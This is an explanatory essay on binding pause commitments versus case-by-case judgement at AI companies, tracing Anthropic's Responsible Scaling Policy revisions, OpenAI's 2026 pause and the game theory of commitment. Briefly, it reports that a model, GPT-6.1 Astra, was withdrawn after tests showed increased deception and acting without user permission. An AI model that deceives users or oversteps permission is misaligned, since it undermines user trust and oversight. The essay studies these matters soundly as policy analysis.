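# Binding safety commitments or case-by-case judgement: should an AI company promise in advance to pause?

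## What the choice is and who faces it

In the AI industry, a safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it will act if its models become dangerous. The most demanding kind is a promise to pause, which means to stop training or releasing more capable models. The commitment is binding if the company makes it hard or impossible to break. A company that relies on case-by-case judgement, which economists call discretion, promises nothing and decides each time what seems best on the evidence it has. The choice falls mainly to the few companies that build the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google.

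### One decision under two policies

Suppose a company has just trained its best model yet. In some tests, the model helps with making a biological weapon well enough to worry the company's specialists. In others, it makes mistakes that would stop a beginner from succeeding. The filters meant to block requests for such help need two more months of work, and a rival is three months behind.

A company that has promised to pause checks what it promised. If the wording was "we will not release a model unless we can rule out that it gives this kind of help", the company has to wait, because the mixed results do not let it rule that out. It waits two months and gives up most of its lead. Its managers may think the danger is small this time, but they made the promise so that the decision would not depend on their opinion on the day.

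At a company that judges each case, managers meet to discuss how likely the danger is, how much the half-finished filters would let through, what the company would lose by waiting, and whether the rival's model will be any safer than theirs. They might wait the two months, release the model to a few hundred vetted customers, or release it to everyone and finish the filters later. Nobody outside the company can predict which option they will choose, and the managers themselves may not know until they meet.

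The two companies may still end up doing the same thing, depending largely on how the promise is worded. If the first company had promised to wait only "if the model has" the dangerous ability, the mixed results would have left its managers arguing over whether the promise applied, and they would have had to rely on judgement anyway.

OpenAI faced something close to this choice in August 2026. It had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own policy classes as "Critical". A month earlier, it had a security incident during model evaluation work involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the models it meant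 to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and continued with smaller ones. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the decision followed from a commitment to step in when capabilities get ahead of safety work. As he described it, the commitment sets neither a test nor a duration, so OpenAI had to decide for itself how long to pause.

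### What counts as a pause

A pause is a halt to training or releasing more capable AI models, for a set time or until some condition holds. It can come at different stages of a model's life, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides into research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move forward. The August halt was a pause of training. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed more deception and a habit of pushing ahead without the user's permission. The company hoped to keep training from the same base model, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, so this was a pause of release only. Anthropic keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of internal research on future models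 for 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

These remedies address different dangers. Holding back a finished model protects the public from its misuse, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that it does not slow the growth of capabilities. A release pause does little for a company that fears losing control of a model inside its own laboratory. "Pacing", a term Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei brought into the debate in September 2026, is milder than a pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him explaining that training continues, but companies take enough time over safeguards and let outside evaluators confirm the results.

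Pauses also differ in who takes part. In a unilateral pause, one company stops regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes this as possible immediately but of limited use, because it would mostly change which company is in front. A pause can also be conditional. In the same essay, Anthropic says it expects it would slow or stop if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. Finally, a pause can rest on an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a danger test stops work on it, the others hear of the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds. The scheme could be voluntary, rest on contracts with a shared auditor, or rest on a formal agreement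 between the companies. A formal agreement commits them most firmly but is also the most likely to break American antitrust law, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Companies usually put their promises in a safety framework, a published policy that describes dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards they require. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that a group of governments initiated.

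Frameworks typically rely on if-then commitments. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the company will delay release or development until safeguards Y are in place. The primer's example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise and fewer still would use it to kill, so a model that supplied it to anyone who asked could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe.

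The "if", which the primer calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a malicious person to a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing such a weapon. The primer describes someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. Under the "then", the company may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this help. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove its refusals. A company that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

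Nobody can test for certain whether a model has crossed this line, because that would mean asking novices to build and release a weapon. Companies rely on substitutes, most often chemistry and biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, and a company can be unable to tell which for months. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

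Frameworks differ in how much they set in advance. In the early versions that the Carnegie Endowment primer compares, OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular safeguards to particular levels of danger. Google DeepMind listed levels and safeguards but left itself to decide case by case which safeguards to apply at which level.

### Strict, simple, binding, conditional

People who argue about these policies often confuse four properties that don't always occur together. A policy is strict if it stops the company at a low level of danger or for a long time. It is simple if it fits in a sentence and leaves little to interpret. It is binding to the degree that breaking or repealing it would hurt the company. It is conditional to the degree that it applies only in stated circumstances. Every if-then commitment is conditional on a test result, but the most disputed condition is whether rivals stop too.

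A company could announce on its website that it will train no larger model for a year. That promise would be strict and simple, but the company could withdraw it at any time. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a real and much milder example. Its length is clear, but *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches commentary of December 2026, objects that Anthropic itself decides where exempt safety work ends and ordinary research begins. The commentary similarly objects to the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run, because no outsider saw the original date and the company alone decides when the delay has served its purpose.

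A policy can also bind without being strict. California's law SB 53 requires openness about safety frameworks and reports of incidents, so a company can comply fully and never pause anything. Anthropic's June 2026 statement about a verified pause would be strict if it took effect, but it depends on every leading rival. Tech Trenches dismissed it at the time as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

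The amount of detail in a policy also doesn't show how binding it is. Safety frameworks can run to dozens of pages, yet Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared their if-then commitments to the first version of a product, describing them as often vague, openly preliminary and due for revision as companies learn. On that view, Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026 was a routine revision, though anyone who had taken the commitment as binding would see it as a broken promise.

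### Few companies, small leads

The rival's three-month lag is realistic. A leading model now costs billions of dollars to develop, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted only five companies that had been able to spend that much, with OpenAI and Anthropic leading in the second quarter of 2026. Google has since challenged them, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker reported Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates from scores on dozens of tests that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind.

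The size of a company's lead limits how long it can stop without losing its place. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls slowing down while staying in front "burning a lead", and slowing down and falling behind "dropping out of the race". An American lead over Chinese developers may last longer than its length in months, though, because they learn a great deal from American models, so an American slowdown would slow them as well. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from those models. Nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer.

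In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished the first Claude but held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. The delay likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

The danger to everyone else also depends on what all the companies do. If three companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If one company stops for good, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. But if the company that stops was more careful than the others, with a risk of only 4 per cent, the total falls only from about 22 per cent to 19. These numbers are invented, but they show why a lone pause can reduce the danger less than hoped. The company most willing to stop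 may be the one that adds the least risk. The calculation leaves out any effect on the other two companies, though influencing them is most of the purpose of a public promise.

The usual model of such a race is the prisoner's dilemma. In a version with two companies, each scores 3 if both go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival goes slowly, 1 instead of 0 if the rival races). So both race and score 1, although both could have scored 3. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead explains this by the same logic, since no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

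Carlsmith doubts that the prisoner's dilemma fits. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your side rushes to build superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the other side does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. It makes sense to rush if the other side is rushing. But if it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may well not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to do what the other does. A rival's believable promise to stop is then a reason to stop as well, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it is a chance to overtake the rival. Carlsmith adds that a competitor who does not believe in the danger will rush in either case.

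### Who the promise is for

Rivals are therefore the first audience for a promise to pause, and they want to know whether the company will really stop and for how long. Governments are another audience. The Carnegie Endowment primer presents voluntary commitments as prototypes for later regulation. TIME reported in 2024 that Amodei hoped Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would press competitors to make similar pledges and eventually inspire binding rules.

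Staff and recruits also pay attention to a company's safety commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new employees who had turned down other companies to tell those companies which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few had done so, other companies almost always took more interest in that practice. Amodei sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. All these audiences know that promises are easy to make, so they look for costly signals, which are actions that an insincere company would not find worthwhile.

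Supporters of binding promises argue that a company under commercial pressure will always find a reason not to pause. They therefore want it to commit in advance, in words plain enough for outsiders to hold it to them.

Defenders of judgement answer that the science is too young for fixed rules, and that a rule can force a careful company to stop when stopping helps a careless one. *We're Not Ready*, an earlier essay on pausing, raises a related worry that if regulation has so many loopholes that compliance is effectively voluntary, the people most concerned about the risks might leave AI development to those least concerned. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how the company would discover this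 and then act on it. He wants Amodei to state plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties.

Some people fall between these camps and would promise to pause only on certain conditions, above all that rivals do the same and that someone can verify it. Anthropic took this position in June 2026 and added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Others think companies should not be the ones to decide. The Carnegie Endowment primer argues that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run, and that the law should bind AI developers more tightly than they would bind themselves.

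## The pause commitment that Anthropic made and withdrew

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. The company revised it three times, then rewrote the whole policy before reaching the levels of danger that would probably have forced it to stop, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise. The case is still the fullest record of a pause commitment in use, because the successive versions are public and the employee who led the rewrite has described how the promise affected people's work.

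### The wording of 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. "Scaling" meant any broad increase in capabilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

The procedures depended on a model's AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic based these levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. The policy covered only catastrophes that a model directly caused, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

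| Level | Models at this level | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No real risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful in practice (Claude 2, in 2023) | Security against opportunistic thieves; usage rules; training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or a low level of autonomy | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to beat; release only after expert testers fail to extract seriously dangerous help |
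| ASL-4 | Undefined in 2023 | Undefined in 2023 |

Anthropic also said it would test a model during training after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model just below the warning level at one test would then be at most four times above that level at the next, still short of the danger at about six times.

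After a warning, training could continue only if the next level's security measures were ready. Otherwise Anthropic would stop training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write a better test and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

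### Softer wording and a missing definition

After a year, Anthropic checked its own compliance and found four ways it had not met the letter of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, and it admitted that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It judged the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexibility.

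Version 2.0 (October 2024) therefore allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three. Anthropic also changed what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. In the summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it no longer wrote that it would pause, but that it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards were in place. A pause was still one way to do that, and a later section covered restrictions on deployment and further scaling. But Anthropic itself would judge whether an interim risk was acceptable, whereas it is a question of fact whether training has stopped.

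Anthropic's announcement, quoted in the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, described the new version as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

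Version 2.0 also set a strict rule that Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In May 2025, this rule led Anthropic to activate ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would be of little help to someone building a biological weapon.

Critics objected that Anthropic had broken its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, which was meant to ensure that the company always knew its next stopping point before reaching it. Whether Anthropic kept the promise depends on what counts as a definition. According to its version history, version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, described abilities that would require more than ASL-3 safeguards, such as substantially helping a moderately resourced state to develop weapons. That partly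 defines ASL-4 capabilities. But a footnote in the 2023 policy explains that an ASL number refers primarily to a set of safety measures, and Anthropic had not decided on those measures for ASL-4. In February 2026 it still called its higher levels "largely undefined".

By then, version 2.0 had replaced the 2023 text. The new version described the work of defining further thresholds as still under way, and required a follow-up test to confirm that a model did not need ASL-4 safeguards. This is a fair defence of the company on procedure, but it also means that Anthropic had loosened the promise seven months before it was due.

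In the same month, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from the people the safeguards had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders.

### What the promise did inside the company

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for a rewrite of its policy the following month and led the work on it. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The account he published alongside version 3.0 in February 2026 is therefore an insider's defence of his own decision, but parts of it are awkward for the company, which is a reason to take them seriously.

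Karnofsky counts protection against jailbreaks as a partial success. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse, and ASL-3 required Anthropic to make jailbreaking difficult for anyone seeking chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the policy created pressure for them. The filters had to run inside the company's products without making them slow or expensive, and somebody had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. This took help from many departments with other priorities. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have got as far without something very much like the policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

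In May 2025 Anthropic also wrote a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Afterwards, when someone proposed changing a filter or exempting a customer from it, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky liked this effect because it discouraged risky changes without forbidding any particular one. He attributes most of the old policy's force to this kind of embarrassment and internal friction, and little to the threat of a pause. If he is right, public goals could have much of the same effect. But Anthropic had both the goals and the threat at the time, so its experience cannot show how well the goals would have worked alone.

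The effects on security were more mixed. The policy led the company to build up its security staff and protect model weights. As a result, it limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes the large weight files slow to steal. Karnofsky calls that limit a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. People inside the company also disagreed about the goal. Some thought even technical staff with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

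He concludes that such a promise works best when the target is ambitious but within reach. He compares it to running five kilometres, where he gets a faster time by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record.

### How the promise discouraged bad news

Karnofsky's most serious criticism is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find its own models dangerous. The policy had two thresholds beyond ASL-3, one for more advanced weapons work and one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Staff generally understood that if a model crossed either threshold, its weights would need to be secure against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security within two years without pausing, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Yet the company's leaders saw a reasonable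 probability that their models would cross these thresholds in that time.

If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed the threshold, it would therefore have had to slow down or stop alone. Karnofsky expected this to damage the company badly and do the public little discernible good.

The test results were open to interpretation, and the people interpreting them worked for the company that would have to pause. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, because good scores on quick tests left it unclear how dangerous the models were. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

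An invented example shows how that can distort a result without anyone lying. Suppose a company may continue without safeguards only if its assessors are 90 per cent confident that a model is below the threshold, and their first estimate is 80 per cent. If the safeguards are ready, the assessors report 80, the company switches the safeguards on and work continues. If the safeguards are years away, managers ask the assessors to look again. They change four judgement calls that could reasonably have gone the other way, such as how to score a half-correct answer or how much weight to give one worried expert, and each change adds 3 points. Nobody looks for changes that would lower the estimate, so it rises to 92 per cent and the model passes.

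Anthropic's decisions fit this pattern, though they do not prove it. In May 2025, when the ASL-3 safeguards were within reach, Anthropic doubted whether they were needed but activated them as a precaution. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. On 10 February 2026, the doubts were about a different threshold, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold.

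Several facts limit what one can conclude from the February decision. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals, which is much less demanding than a pause. The company published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, because it did not want to rely on its subjective assessments alone. Karnofsky reports an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare models below the thresholds or safeguards on track, but does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

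If assessors lean towards the answer that lets their employer carry on, his account could also support a different remedy, in which the company keeps its promise and someone outside the company does the assessing. Anthropic argues that broad outside review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it.

### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. Besides the ambiguous tests, it blamed the change on a political climate hostile to regulation and on requirements that one company might be unable to meet. One example it gave was the research institute RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights, which RAND itself describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

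The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. At the higher thresholds, for instance, developers would probably need security against theft by hostile states. Under the old policy, Anthropic presented some of these measures as its own obligations.

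Every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead with them. The reports include models that only employees use, if those models pose significant extra risk. They give their conclusions in degrees, whereas the old system determined only whether a model needed the next level of safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour as "very unlikely" and judges that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

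The third new element is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments but publicly grades itself on. One goal was to build an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is consistent with Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get things done, but meeting a goal that is within the company's reach is a much easier test than keeping a promise to pause.

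By July 2026 Anthropic had amended the new policy four times. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, does not commit the company to pause whether or not others do, on the grounds that a lone pause could let less careful developers set the pace. Whether Anthropic takes stronger measures depends largely on what its competitors do. In April it had added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate. Anthropic therefore now decides whether to pause mostly case by case.

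The thresholds still have consequences. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written article in Swedish, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. But crossing a threshold now calls for safeguards, research and disclosure, whereas under version 1.0 it could have stopped training.

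### Keep it, use the exception, or drop it

Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they compare three options the company had once it expected to miss its own requirements.

Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind other developers and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and invoked the exception for cases where rivals lacked similar safeguards. That would have let it release the model, but it would also have given it a reason to argue that it was adding little to the existing danger, even when it was adding a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly, explained why and added other measures. Williams and Freund prefer this last option because they think honesty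 about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

Their preference depends heavily on their prediction that Anthropic was unlikely to actually pause. Because they already believed this, they thought dropping the promise gave up little. Someone who thought there was a one-in-three chance of a real pause would see a much larger loss. Williams and Freund say such a pause would have been a believable signal of serious danger and could have prompted others to act. They doubt that a Risk Report would get the same reaction if it found the risk unacceptable but justified releasing the model anyway.

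The third option also had more than one version. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have taken on further unconditional duties without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it released models above some level of capability. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

Karnofsky considered drafting the new policy and holding it back until Anthropic needed the exception. He thought this would leave staff with two incompatible plans, one for achievable improvements and another for safeguards the company did not expect to build. He also feared that dropping the promise at the last moment would do more to encourage rivals to cut corners than an early, reasoned change would.

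### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports the AI safety community, objects that Anthropic's staff presented the policy as binding. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. He says they also contrasted it with vaguer promises and explicitly told him to hold Anthropic to it. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause.

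In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments. But he argues that it broke promises people had relied on, which made future trust harder between laboratories and with governments. In his second post on the rewrite, he advises readers to treat the new text as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

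Karnofsky accepts that the old policy gave people the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. He denies that such a pause was ever the main aim. He says the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says he always expected revisions, and would have argued for a far less ambitious policy had he known that people would treat it as sacred. He also doubts that many people were misled in the way critics describe, because he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. Habryka's testimony is one such account, though it concerns private conversations that outsiders can't check.

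Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the policy in 2023 because it stated clearly when the company would pause. He stands by that description of the text, but says he had always said the approach depended on regulation following. He thinks regulation now looks extremely unlikely, so Anthropic was right to turn to transparency. His critics answer that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can simply change the conditions for doing so. Karnofsky thinks this exaggerates how easy the change was, because it took him about a year of effort.

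A reader in 2023 had good grounds to think that Anthropic would pause even if other developers did not. The company warned against a race to the bottom in a footnote to the policy, writing that another developer's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. In version 3.4, it describes the old policy as a commitment to safeguards "without regard to" whether other developers did the same.

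Karnofsky says that Anthropic's policy always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That fits version 2.0 much better than version 1.0. As Williams and Freund point out, the original exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. In an introduction to such policies published the same month, METR suggested a broader exception for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, but version 1.0 did not include one.

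The same reader had no grounds to think the promise was permanent. Anthropic wrote on the first page that the policy would evolve, and gave its board the power to change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. But Anthropic also said it expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting the tests, and removing the pause commitment was a much larger change.

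The policy's wording allowed Anthropic to withdraw its promise, and Anthropic did so before the promise required a pause. Someone who had taken a job there because the company had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind could still fairly feel misled. Anthropic had advertised the pause as the policy's most notable feature and had said much less about how easily its board could remove it.

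## Why a promise can do better than choosing well each time

A binding promise to pause can do better than choosing well each time when other people act first and base what they do on what they expect the company to do later. If nobody acted on such expectations, Anthropic's move to deciding case by case would seem to be a pure gain, provided its managers choose well. They could still pause whenever pausing is best, and they could carry on in cases where a promise would have stopped them for no good reason.

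### A game between two companies

Suppose company A will soon decide whether to pause, but its rival B must decide first whether to slow down or race. B slows down only if it expects A to pause. The invented numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for A.

| | A pauses | A proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| B slows down | 8 | 10 |
| B races | 0 | 3 |

If A is free to choose, it proceeds. That gives it 10 instead of 8 if B has slowed down, and 3 instead of 0 if B has raced, so A's managers are right to proceed whatever B has done. But B can predict this, so it races, and A gets 3.

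If A has bound itself to pause and B knows this, B slows down, A pauses and A gets 8. A gains 5 points by giving up its better option. It would not have got the 10 by staying free, because B slows down only for a rival it expects to pause.

The trouble is that A decides after B. If A had to decide first, and B could see its decision, A would pause without any promise, since pausing would lead to 8 and proceeding to 3. A binding promise gives A the advantage of going first even though it decides last. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) describes commitment as equivalent to a first move that works by changing what the other side expects.

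B wants to do what the other side does, like a player in a stag hunt, while A has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. If B also had prisoner's-dilemma preferences, it would race even when A was bound to pause, and A would get 0. Schelling shows that when both sides have these preferences and choose at the same time, promises help only if both sides make them.

### Schelling and the power to bind oneself

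Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, states the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, then seeing it at work continually during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

In his example, a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The weakness is that the seller could find the third person and offer a small sum to cancel the bet.

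The house-buyer gains at the seller's expense, whereas a promise to pause is meant to leave both sides better off. Schelling also gives examples in which a binding promise would help both sides. Companies benefit from the legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they could not take it to court. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear not to inform on him, but both may suffer because the prisoner cannot make the promise binding.

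The case of Schelling's that most resembles an AI company's is that of a country about to acquire a decisive weapon for surprise attack. Its enemy may strike in desperation while it still can. The country may therefore be safer if it gives up the weapon unilaterally, provided it can convince the enemy that it has done so.

In all these cases, the commitment works only if the other side sees and understands it. Otherwise, Schelling warns, binding oneself needlessly gives up flexibility. In the game above, it would also leave A worse off. If A binds itself but B has not heard of the promise or does not believe it, B races, A pauses anyway, and A gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have had without the promise.

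### The inflation example

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same trap in a setting with no rival. A government and its public both want low inflation and low unemployment. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour turns out cheaper than firms had planned for, and they hire more people. As an equation:

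unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

The natural rate is the unemployment rate when inflation matches expectations, and the positive number λ measures how strongly an inflation surprise affects unemployment.

Kydland and Prescott present the rest as a diagram, but invented numbers are easier to follow. In this example, the natural rate of unemployment is 5 per cent and λ is one half, so every 2 points of unexpected inflation lower unemployment by 1 point. The harm to society is the unemployment rate plus one-sixteenth of the square of the inflation rate. Squaring the inflation rate makes high inflation much worse than mild inflation.

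If the public expects stable prices and the government delivers them, unemployment is 5 per cent and the harm is 5. But once firms and workers have fixed their wages, inflation of 4 per cent would cut unemployment to 3 per cent, for a harm of 3 + 1 = 4. No other inflation rate gives a lower total, so a government that always does what is best at the time chooses 4 per cent.

The public knows what the government wants and can work this out, so it comes to expect 4 per cent inflation. Since inflation at that rate no longer surprises anyone, unemployment stays at 5 per cent and the harm is 5 + 1 = 6. Going back to stable prices would make things worse, because inflation 4 points below expectations would push unemployment up to 7 per cent, for a harm of 7. So the government delivers 4 per cent, and the country gets more inflation and no extra jobs. If the government had been required to keep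 prices stable, and people had believed it would, the harm would have been only 5.

The four results rank in the same order as company A's. Surprising everyone is best (a harm of 4, corresponding to A's 10), but a government cannot surprise people who understand it. Keeping a rule that people believe is second (5, to A's 8), choosing freely is third (6, to A's 3), and keeping a rule that nobody believes is worst (7, to A's 0).

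Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best beforehand but its maker no longer prefers it when the time comes. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize identifies this as the key insight of their 1977 article. What a government does later affects what people do now, because they anticipate it. But by the time the government chooses, those people have already acted, so it treats their behaviour as fixed and ignores the effect its choice had on them. Kydland and Prescott show that choosing the best action each time gives the best overall result only if that effect is zero or makes no difference to anyone's welfare.

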